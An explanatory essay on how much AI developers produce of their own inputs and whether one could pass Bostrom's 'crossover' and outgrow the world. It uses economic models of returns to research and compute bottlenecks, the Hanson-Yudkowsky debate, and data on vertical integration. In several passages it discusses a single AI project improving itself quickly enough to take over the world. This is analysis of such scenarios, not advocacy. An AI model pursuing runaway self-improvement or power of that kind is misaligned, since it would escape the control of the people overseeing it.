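# How much AI organisations produce of their own inputs, and how hard it would be for one to exceed the rest of the world

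## The question, and what counts as an organisation's own input

An organisation that develops artificial intelligence (AI) gets most of its inputs from others. It buys chips that other companies design and manufacture, trains its models on text that the public wrote, uses methods that universities and rival laboratories published, and hires people educated elsewhere. It also produces some inputs itself, such as software tools, unpublished methods and AI models that help its staff write code. Its self-supply share is the fraction of its inputs that it produces itself, with each input weighted by its importance to the organisation's progress.

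Interest in that share comes from an old idea about machines that design machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with this passage. Good did not discuss how much of the improvement would come from the machine and how much from everyone else.

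The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the dynamics of such an explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, covered its fourth chapter that October in *Superintelligence 6* and suggested some research projects. One was an empirical question: "How much do contemporary organizations contribute to their own inputs?" In other words, how hard would it be for a single project to contribute more to its own inputs than the rest of the world does? The rest of the world means every person, firm and state outside the project. A project that passed this threshold might set off a strong feedback, with each improvement helping it to make the next.

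### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

In that chapter Bostrom asks how long a machine would take to get from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it. He models the process with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom thinks organisations are very recalcitrant, since people work very hard at improving them and the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. For AI he thinks recalcitrance might be low. The software might lack only one insight, a capable system might read the whole internet in a short time, and a project might buy far more hardware. The internet and the hardware would be easy gains only because other people had already made them. A commenter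 on Grace's notes also doubts that anyone would reach human-level AI with such easy gains still untouched.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, rejects the conclusion Bostrom draws from this and complains that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. But Benthall's version of the equation makes the question about inputs easier to see. He writes optimisation power as αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is the work the system does on itself, and β is the work that outsiders, such as a team of researchers, do on it. If αI is 10 and β is 90, the system supplies a tenth of the effort. To supply more than half, it has to become more than nine times as capable if the outsiders' effort stays the same, and more than eighteen times as capable if their effort doubles.

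Bostrom calls that point the crossover. Beyond it, the system's further improvement comes more from its own actions than from the work of others. Grace restates it as "a point at which the inputs to a project are mostly its own outputs". Bostrom's definition applies to a machine, so the engineers who built it count as outsiders. A project could be a whole company, including its staff, so Grace's version applies to organisations that exist now.

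Which arguments deserve attention depends on where the crossover lies. If it is close to the present state of AI, the arguments that matter are about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next. If a project would find it very hard to produce most of its own inputs, Grace suggests looking harder at the arguments for fast progress before that point. The economist Robin Hanson, for one, doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the world.

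Crossing over would not guarantee an explosion either. Yudkowsky compares reinvested intelligence to neutrons in a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if k is below one. Similarly, an AI could do all the work of improving itself and still stop making progress if each round of work yielded less than the one before.

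Grace uses Google as an example of feedback in an ordinary company. Suppose Google improves its search engine so that people find things 10% faster. Google's own employees also search the internet, for perhaps a couple of minutes a day, which she puts at 0.5% of their working hours. The improvement therefore saves them 0.05% of their work time, and Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Further improvements to search would add little, because even instantaneous search would save only 0.5% of employees' time and make them about 1.005 times as fast, unless they found new uses for it.

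She then imagines a Google that also coordinates its employees' meals, organises their thoughts and drives their cars. If it improved all of those services by 10% at once, the staff might become close to 10% more productive, and this Google would have reached the crossover. The improvement is 10% in both cases, but in the second much more of the company's work runs through its own products. The 0.5% is a guess about a single product. It leaves out the software that Google's engineers write for each other, so the company's real self-supply share must have been higher. An AI model that writes code for the people training its successor is the same kind of product as the search engine, but they could use it for a much larger share of their working hours.

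### What goes into an AI model

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long list of numbers and a procedure for turning an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The numbers start out random. In training, a computer gives the network an example, measures how wrong its guess was and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Compute is the processing capacity for all that arithmetic. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Developers also need compute to try out ideas on smaller models and to run the finished model for customers. Benthall argues that hardware sets a hard limit, because a program can rewrite itself to run more efficiently but cannot exceed the maximum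 speed of its machine.

Data is the material the network learns from. Most of it is text, code and images that people produced for other purposes. Developers then add examples that show the model how to respond, ratings of which of two answers people prefer, and problems whose answers a computer can check. Models write some of this material. Benthall argues that no system can gather data entirely on its own, because it has to interact with whatever it is learning about. That seems right for facts about the outside world but less convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often set a problem and verify the solution without human help.

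Algorithms are the methods: the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting its numbers, and the recipe for mixing and ordering the data. Algorithmic progress means that a developer gets the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. Unlike a chip, a method can be used by any number of organisations at the same time, and a developer may use a published method without paying its inventor. Benthall sees little room for a system to improve itself through algorithms alone, because there is a limit to how accurately it can draw inferences from its data. That limit is real, but he doesn't estimate how far below it present systems are, which would determine how long such improvement could last.

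Research labour is the work of finding better methods and making them run. Researchers propose a change, write the code, train a small model with and without the change, compare the results and decide whether to include it in the next large model. Engineers keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. For most of the field's history people did nearly all of this work, but AI models now do some of it. Research labour is therefore the input that a developer can most directly supply with its own models instead of hiring people.

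Money, which comes from customers or investors, buys the other inputs. Spending is the most obvious way to weight the inputs against each other because it is easy to observe, but it gives anything free a weight of zero. A developer may depend heavily on a public encyclopaedia, or on a training method from another laboratory's paper, and neither appears in its accounts. Weighting by spending alone would make that developer look much more self-sufficient than it is.

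### Four meanings of "contribute"

Contributing an input can mean owning it, making it, paying for it from one's own revenue, or being the party without whom it would not exist. Different parties can fit these meanings, even for a single object. Suppose a developer buys one B200, an AI processor from the American company Nvidia, and puts it in its own data centre.

The developer owns the chip but did not make any of it. (Many developers rent capacity instead, in which case a cloud company owns the chip.) Nvidia designed the processor, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricated the silicon and joined the parts, and other manufacturers supplied the memory.

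Who paid for the chip depends on where the developer got its money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of a Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*, though he later added that prices would vary because Nvidia prefers to sell whole systems. If subscribers' fees covered the price, the developer exchanged its own output for the chip and in that sense contributed it. If the money came from investors, they contributed the chip, in the hope of future output.

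Under the last meaning, a party produces the chip if the chip would not exist without that party. This is true of Nvidia and TSMC, and probably of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on silicon. Each is responsible for the whole chip, so their shares add up to far more than 100%. The developer's share may be zero, because when chips are scarce another customer would have taken it.

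Price also doesn't show who matters most. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the logic die, the silicon that does the computing, at $900 and the advanced packaging that connects it to the memory at $1,100. Epoch AI derived these approximate figures from public reporting, analysts' estimates and company disclosures. TSMC's fabrication and packaging together come to only 5 to 7% of the selling price, while Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is around 80%. Measuring contributions in dollars would therefore greatly understate how much TSMC matters to AI.

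For the feedback that Grace asks about, an input counts as an organisation's own if the organisation makes it. When an organisation uses its own product to make an input, improving the product directly improves the input. Owning an input has no such effect, since a B200 in the developer's data centre doesn't run faster when the developer's model improves. Paying for inputs from revenue does create a kind of feedback, because a better model earns more and the developer buys more chips, but this can go no faster than other firms can build chips and factories. A developer can also contribute to its own inputs indirectly. If Nvidia's engineers use the developer's model to design their next processor, the developer has made a small part of a chip that it will later buy. A careful count of self-supply would include that part, but nobody outside Nvidia is in a good position to measure it.

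### Supplying oneself and outgrowing the world

The crossover concerns only where an organisation's inputs come from, though people often confuse it with the point at which an organisation's output exceeds that of the rest of the world economy. A remote farm that grows its own food, saves its own seed and makes its own tools passed the crossover long ago, but its share of world output is negligible. Such a farm is close to autarky, the condition of producing everything one uses without trade. Conversely, a commenter on Grace's notes points out that even the fastest growth does not imply crossover, because a massive project might keep trading with everyone else and benefiting largely from their innovations.

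Part of the confusion may come from Bostrom's chart of a machine's growth, in which the machine passes human level, then the crossover, then the capability of all human civilisation, each drawn as a fixed line. Grace suggests in her summary that he probably meant the curve as an example and not as a prediction. In a simple model of her own, a project that starts with the world's help reaches the crossover only when it has grown as large as the world. It is also doubtful that the lines should be fixed. Other people's contributions to AI would grow as civilisation became more capable, which would raise the crossover. The rest of the world also includes all the other AI projects, which would presumably be growing fast at the same time.

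Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that if AI makes economies grow faster the larger they get, a country with more than half of world output could stop trading and still outgrow everyone else. Below that threshold it could not, because the other countries could form a larger trading bloc. Forethought calls this argument speculative. The United States produces about a quarter of world output.

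One objection concerns self-supply. No country can make advanced chips alone, and a United States that cut itself off would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could produce more of them. Forethought replies with an illustration in which a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third, so a country that began with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The country in this illustration passes the output threshold while it still depends on others for essential inputs, and loses output only afterwards, as it learns to do without them.

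For a company, the order would more likely be the reverse. Forethought considers a developer that monopolises the most advanced AI and so controls nearly all of the world's quality-adjusted cognitive labour. Such a company would have more research labour of its own than everyone else could offer it. It would still produce far less than half of world output, because output also requires factories, machines and raw materials. To pass half, it would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up, which Forethought thinks is plausible but unlikely. It might pass Bostrom's crossover much sooner, with hardly any factories of its own, if research labour mattered enough to its progress to outweigh the chips it was still buying.

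## How self-supply turns into faster growth

An organisation that produces most of its own inputs can grow at an increasing rate. Grace's *Superintelligence 6* compares two imaginary projects that each start at a tenth of the world's size and at first grow at the same pace. One makes all of its own inputs, while the other initially gets most of its improvement from the world. The self-supplied project takes far less time to reach its "singularity", when its size in the model becomes infinite, and its final rise is more abrupt.

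A simple law shows how this can happen. It is only an illustration:

growth per unit of time = c × (inputs)²

Here c measures how well a project turns inputs into growth. Suppose the world stays at size 1 and each project starts at size 0.1. The self-supplied project has only itself as input, so its inputs are 0.1. The helped project also has the world's input, so its inputs are 1.1. For both to start growing at 0.01 per unit of time, c has to be 1 for the self-supplied project but only 1/121 for the helped one.

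The self-supplied project doubles by time 5, reaches the world's size at time 9 and becomes infinite at time 10. By then the helped project has grown only from 0.1 to 0.21. It reaches the world's size, and therefore the crossover, at time 49.5 and becomes infinite at time 110.

This doesn't mean a project should refuse help. Grace set the two projects to start at the same pace, so the one with eleven times the inputs has to be much worse at using them. If it were equally good at using them, it would become infinite at time 0.91, long before the self-supplied project.

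Self-supply changes how strongly growth feeds back into further growth. When the self-supplied project doubles in size, its inputs double and its absolute growth quadruples. When the helped project doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, its inputs rise from 1.1 to 1.2 and its absolute growth rises by only 19%. Its percentage growth falls from 10% per unit of time at the start to 3.3% at the crossover, and only then begins to rise.

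### Returns to research and the threshold

In that example, percentage growth starts to rise exactly at the crossover, but only because the example squares the inputs. In general, the turning point also depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains r with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the available computers can run one researcher. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two. If each further doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first takes 2 months, the second takes 1.5, and the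 software becomes infinitely efficient after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.6 in the first, where they get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and about 1.7 in the second, where the workforce grows faster.

These researchers supply all of their own research input. The same reasoning works for an organisation that supplies only part of it. Let A be the level of its technology and R its research input. Economists often model research with an equation like this one:

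percentage growth of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

λ sets how much faster progress becomes with more research, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. (This β is unrelated to the one in Benthall's equation.) Suppose that the organisation's own contribution to R grows in proportion to A, and let W stand for what the rest of the world contributes:

R = A^s × W^(1−s)

The exponent s is the self-supply share. If the organisation's technology improves by 1%, its research input rises by about s%. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

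percentage growth of A = A^(λs − β) × W^(λ(1−s))

If W stays constant, growth accelerates by itself only when λs is greater than β, which means s must exceed 1/r. The organisation has to supply more than 83% of its inputs if r is 1.2, and more than 33% if r is 3. If r is below 1, growth doesn't accelerate by itself even when the organisation supplies all of its inputs.

Below the threshold, A can grow steadily only if growth in W offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In steady growth, A grows r(1−s)/(1−rs) times as fast as W. The table gives this multiple for several values of r and s.

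| Returns to research | s = 0 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 6 |
| r = 3 | 3 | 6 | runaway | runaway |

Suppose the world's contribution grows by 5% a year and r is 1.2. An organisation that supplies none of its own inputs improves by 6% a year, one that supplies half improves by 7.5%, and one that supplies 80% improves by 30%. The last organisation still depends on the world, though from outside its growth might look like the start of an explosion. If the world's contribution stopped growing, the organisation's rate of improvement would gradually fall towards zero. When r is below 1, more self-supply makes long-run growth slower, because the organisation relies less on the world's growing contribution and more on its own research, which can't keep up as new ideas get harder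 to find.

So supplying half of one's inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for runaway growth. If r were 3, an organisation's growth would run away when it supplied 40% of its inputs, before it reached the crossover. An organisation that supplied 70% would be past the crossover, but if r were 1.2 it would grow only 2.25 times as fast as the world's contribution. The crossover and the threshold for runaway growth coincide only when r is 2, as in the squared law.

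Measuring s is harder than defining it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a firm chooses its inputs to minimise its costs, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. This is convenient for chips and salaries, but it still gives free inputs no weight.

### Estimates of r

Forethought collects estimates of r for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI. The central estimates are 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

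Forethought then adjusts these numbers upward. They mostly measure efficiency, so they leave out software that lets a system do something new. Counting such software might double r. Improvements that come after the main training run, or that make a finished model run faster, multiply the gains from better training and might also raise r by up to a factor of two. Forethought's best guess for r in AI software is therefore about 1 to 4.

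All of these estimates come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the amount of hardware stays constant. It also warns that counting the researchers in a field ignores changes in their average quality. Fields also borrow ideas from each other, which is a further problem for anyone interested in self-supply. If computer vision advances because of an idea from language modelling, counting only vision researchers makes their work look more productive than it was.

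The threshold depends heavily on r, which is uncertain. If r is 4, an organisation needs to supply only a quarter of its inputs, and if r is 2, it needs to supply half. At 1 or below, no share is large enough. Hardware research seems to have had higher returns, about 7 historically and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though Forethought thinks these might be overestimates.

Progress doesn't always follow research spending closely. Grace found surprisingly little relationship between rich countries' funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, and several measures of the technologies' performance. She had not investigated why.

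Even with r below 1, progress would stay fast for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, AI has just taken over all AI research, software efficiency is doubling in a month, and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. If r were 3, the same four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### When one input cannot replace another

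The formula for R assumes that inputs substitute for each other smoothly, which has two implications that are each probably not quite true. Under the formula, if the world's contribution stopped growing, the organisation could always make up for it by contributing enough itself, and s would stay the same however lopsided the mixture became.

In Grace's comparison, outside and inside inputs add up, so a project can replace one with the other without limit. The helped project supplies 9% of its own inputs at the start and half at the crossover, and its share keeps rising towards 100%. When inputs add up this way, the share that a growing project supplies itself will eventually pass any threshold below 100% if the project keeps growing.

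Other inputs are complements, like flour and eggs in a cake. A baker with unlimited flour but only a dozen eggs can't make many cakes. Similarly, an AI developer's models could supply abundant research labour, but the developer might still be short of chips. As labour becomes more abundant, each extra unit adds less, so labour's effective share in the formula falls towards zero. The input that the organisation can't make then limits output.

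Cunningham and colleagues give a version of this for algorithms. Suppose a model needs two processes that each use half of its compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the model would become only twice as efficient. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to AI systems that have fully replaced human researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, progress becomes explosive when r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the weight of research labour in R has to exceed 1/r, which is the same threshold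 as before, with labour as the part that the AI supplies. If σ is below 1, there is no explosion unless progress would already have been explosive with a fixed number of human researchers, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

The middle case requires a high value of r. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training AI models. If labour had the same weight in research, a company whose AI did all of the research would need r to be above 3. That threshold isn't comparable with Forethought's lower range of 0.5 to 2, because that range already includes a deduction for fixed hardware.

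To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company's headcount, wages, compute use and the price of compute in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that if companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes.

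The first specification uses the raw quantity of research compute and gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ. At that value, compute and labour would be easy to substitute for each other, and an explosion based on software alone would be plausible.

The paper's second specification counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. These models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

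Neither result is very reliable. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages are extrapolated from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This is a serious problem for the second specification, because the fixed ratio makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

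The ratio of research to training compute, one third, may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That would make the ratio nine to one, though the two figures may classify compute differently.

The first specification has better data but fails a different check. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. This is some evidence for a bottleneck, though 27 observations from four companies are too few to be conclusive.

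Forethought suggests several ways around a shortage of compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and abundant AI researchers could design experiments better, catch bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. These are good reasons to doubt that σ is zero. But they help less if a developer keeps enlarging its models, because it can't run more tests at the frontier if the compute each test needs grows as fast as efficiency improves.

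### How strong the feedback is now

Whitfill and Wu ask what would happen after AI had replaced human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, ask whether the partial help that AI gives today is already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. By this they mean that AI progress would speed up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is that three quantities multiplied together exceed 1:

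- the return to research, which is r
- the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable
- the percentage rise in AI capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient

Multiplying the last two gives the rise in research effort that follows from a 1% improvement in algorithms. This product plays the role that s does in the simpler model, but s could not exceed 1 because an organisation's own contribution grew only in proportion to its technology. A smarter model might improve research more than proportionally, so in this version an acceleration is possible even if r is below 1.

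Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have been tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Gaining one point on the index requires algorithms to be roughly 15% more efficient, which takes roughly 15% more research effort when r is 1. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if each extra point increases research effort by at least that much.

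The best available comparison suggests that each point adds about 9% to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that increase compounds at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough, although they seem to be getting stronger.

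The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only engineers' own tasks, while research as a whole also depends on compute. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a doubling over those 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

The verdict is reasonable on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, but one plausible substitution could change it. They also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using it in place of their threefold figure raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. The 9% is also an average, and the most recent models may add much more per point than the earlier ones did.

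Their calibration also leaves out the feedback through revenue. Including it would make the condition easier to meet, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to work more slowly than the research loop. Developers currently fund much of their spending with investors' money, so the link from better models to bigger budgets depends partly on what investors expect.

The condition is harder to meet for two reasons. Some algorithmic improvements seem to work mainly at large scale, so a developer that found them with a fixed number of chips might not benefit much until it had more chips. AI may also become very good at improving algorithms whose performance a computer can check while remaining poor at other work. A company's progress in that narrow ability could then accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

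### Whether growth could become infinite

Several of these models contain a vertical asymptote, a date at which some quantity becomes infinite. Hardly anyone expects that to happen literally, but real progress might follow such a curve for a while. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this is harder than the models suggest, because they treat improvement as continuous. In reality, a developer has to finish one generation of AI before it can help build the next.

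Grace's self-supplied project became infinite at time 10 when it grew continuously under the squared law. If it can reinvest its gains only once per unit of time, its size at time 10 is 0.61. It passes the size of the world by time 12 and is more than 1,600 times as large as the world by time 15. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the project never becomes infinite, because it goes through a finite number of generations in any period and each adds a finite amount.

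For growth to reach an asymptote, the generations have to get shorter fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. If the first takes one year, the second half a year, the third a quarter and so on, they all fit into two years, and even a fixed improvement in each generation would lead to an asymptote. If they instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, and no improvement in each generation would be large enough to produce an asymptote.

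Forethought's earlier report suggested that training runs could keep getting shorter. A developer that made training 30 times as efficient could use some of the gain to train a model in a third of the time and the rest to make the model more powerful. Ord doubts that this can continue indefinitely and expects the time per generation to reach a minimum.

That floor would differ greatly between parts of AI development. Improving the software around a finished model can take seconds, and designing a better main training run takes months. Ord suggests that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changed. The slowest loops depend on other companies, and a developer can't shorten them just by training its own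 models faster.

Ord thinks growth could plausibly start out exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens each generation, become exponential again at a faster rate once the generations can't get any shorter, and eventually plateau. Measurements taken during the acceleration could not show whether an asymptote lay ahead, because that depends on how the process behaves later. A result above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would be only limited evidence for an explosion.

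Progress could still be fast without an asymptote or further acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased after that, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

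## How self-reliant firms are in other industries

Firms in established industries make few of their own inputs, and Robin Hanson expects future AI projects to depend on others in the same way. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), he argued that futurists overestimate how independent the technologies they imagine would be.

Hanson's explanation is that for most of human existence, people lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. In the last few centuries towns, regions and finally countries specialised, and a single product may now contain parts and materials from several continents. The gains from specialisation are far larger than the cost of transport, partly because specialists who work near each other get better at improving what they do. He thinks human intuition hasn't adjusted to this, so people picture a future colony or laboratory as something like a tribe.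 A space colony could exchange any amount of information with Earth but could import only a tiny fraction of its materials. Hardly anyone wants to build a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica, though either would be easier than building one in space.

Hanson applies the same reasoning to what he calls a local singularity, in which one small group improves a technology so quickly that it can take over the world. He accepts that growth could again become much faster, since the world economy doubled about every fifteen years in the twentieth century, compared with every thousand years or so before the industrial revolution. But the whole economy grew together, because each region used advances from the others, and when regions were isolated the smaller ones grew more slowly. A local singularity would require a technology whose progress depended only on advances in that same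 technology, which a small group could keep producing at will, and that progress would have to be enough to take over the world. Hanson knew of no such technology.

The historical part of the argument is plausible but loosely supported. Hanson gives no growth figures for isolated regions, and those regions lost access to outside goods and ideas at the same time. An AI developer that stopped buying from abroad could still read foreign papers, so it would be better off than they were.

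One of his forecasts also looks wrong now. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single program that could pass for human in conversation. Such programs are now the AI industry's main product. But their makers are no more self-sufficient than other companies, which shows that a firm can make a very general product while depending on the whole world to do so.

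Hanson accepts that a high degree of autarky is physically possible. He doubts that people will choose it, because small groups that trade start far ahead of isolated ones, and both become more capable over time.

### Tools that improve tools

Hanson debated the subject online with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in November 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes tools form a loop, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A, and the whole set may then improve quickly. UberTool has found a promising loop and plans to keep the main improvements to itself, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.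 Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He thought that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that only three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whom he discussed the next day on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and he then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people have understood so early both that a technology would be powerful and what its tools would look like.

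Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Overcoming Bias' *Friendly Teams* attributes this to the thousands of small insights a useful tool requires beyond its main idea, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed with a plan that looks unreasonable for UberTool.

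Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world, but for a different reason. Writing is mostly thinking of good sentences and arguments, and a word processor helps only with getting them onto the page. Like a better search engine at Google, it makes its users only slightly more productive. A firm that gets most of its progress from others is limited in the same way. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. By the rule in the previous section, its returns to research would have to exceed 100 before its growth could accelerate by itself.

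He also compared the team with the number of people outside it. Suppose the rest of the world has a thousand times as many people, and a 50% gain in the team's productivity leads to further gains of 10% and then 1%. The team becomes 1.67 times as productive, which makes almost no difference when it is outnumbered a thousand to one.

Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore largely agree about the past, but they disagree about what happens if UberTool is itself a mind. Yudkowsky thinks it could automate more and more of the intellectual labour that the outside world had been doing, and its improvements would apply to a growing part of its own progress. He adds that the more of its supplies a company makes itself, the more its improvements can compound.

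Hanson also argued that dependence holds a leader back because, when firms need inputs from each other, part of its gain goes to its suppliers. Nvidia's margin on the B200 shows how large that part can be.

Engelbart is only one case, and a weak test of UberTool's plan, because he wasn't trying to keep his tools secret or overtake anyone, and a lack of money ended the work before it could compound for long. A commenter on Hanson's blog suggested that companies like Google are a better example, since they use what the rest of the world produces and keep their internal tools private. Yudkowsky thought such secrets gave a firm one small advantage on top of the progress it received from outside. The size of that advantage depends partly on how quickly knowledge leaks, which he and Hanson also disputed.

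### What firms buy and what they ship to themselves

The ratio of purchased inputs to sales, which can be calculated from national accounts, is a simple measure of how much firms depend on suppliers. If a bakery sells bread for $100 and spends $40 on flour, power and other supplies, its ratio is 40%. The other $60 is its value added, which covers wages, profits and the cost of its ovens. In recent United States accounts, purchased inputs are a little over two fifths of gross output across the whole economy and roughly three fifths in manufacturing.

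The ratio of value added to revenue measures self-supply poorly, because value added shows how much work a firm does but not whether it uses its own products in that work. A law firm buys few supplies, so most of its revenue is value added, but it doesn't use its legal advice to improve its lawyers. The accounts also count equipment as investment rather than as supplies, so an AI developer that buys its chips appears less dependent on suppliers than one that rents the same chips from a cloud company.

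Shipping records give more direct evidence. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) used them to examine whether vertically integrated American firms, which own several stages of a production chain, ship goods from one stage to the next. Such a firm might own a plant that makes fans and another that puts them into freezers. Plants in these firm-owned chains were only 11% of manufacturing plants in 1997 but had about 69% of manufacturing revenue.

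Atalay and colleagues combined a census of business establishments with surveys from 1993 and 1997 in which plants reported a sample of their shipments. They counted two industries as linked if at least 1% of one industry's sales went to the other. This gave them 67,500 plants at the supplying end of a chain and 6.3 million shipments. They treated a shipment as internal if it went to a postal code where the firm owned a plant further down the chain. Some of those shipments must have gone to other companies nearby, so in this respect the method overstates self-supply.

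Even so, half of the plants shipped nothing to the firm's own downstream plants. The median plant sent them less than 0.1% of its output by value, and a plant at the 90th percentile sent about 38%. Only 1.2% of plants shipped only within the firm. The median rises to 4.9% when shipments to any plant the firm owned are included. It was also 4.9% in twelve industries that economists often use as case studies of integration, including oil refining, cement and aerospace parts.

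These figures show where a plant's output goes, whereas the self-supply share concerns where a firm's inputs come from. A company could use $10 million of its own copper, sell $90 million more, and still make all the copper it needs. Atalay and colleagues therefore also calculated internal shipments as a share of the most that the firm could have supplied to itself, which is the smaller of what its upstream plants shipped and what its downstream plants used. The median was 0.3%. A tenth of the firms were above 67%, and a few were above 100%, which is impossible and shows that the measure is noisy.

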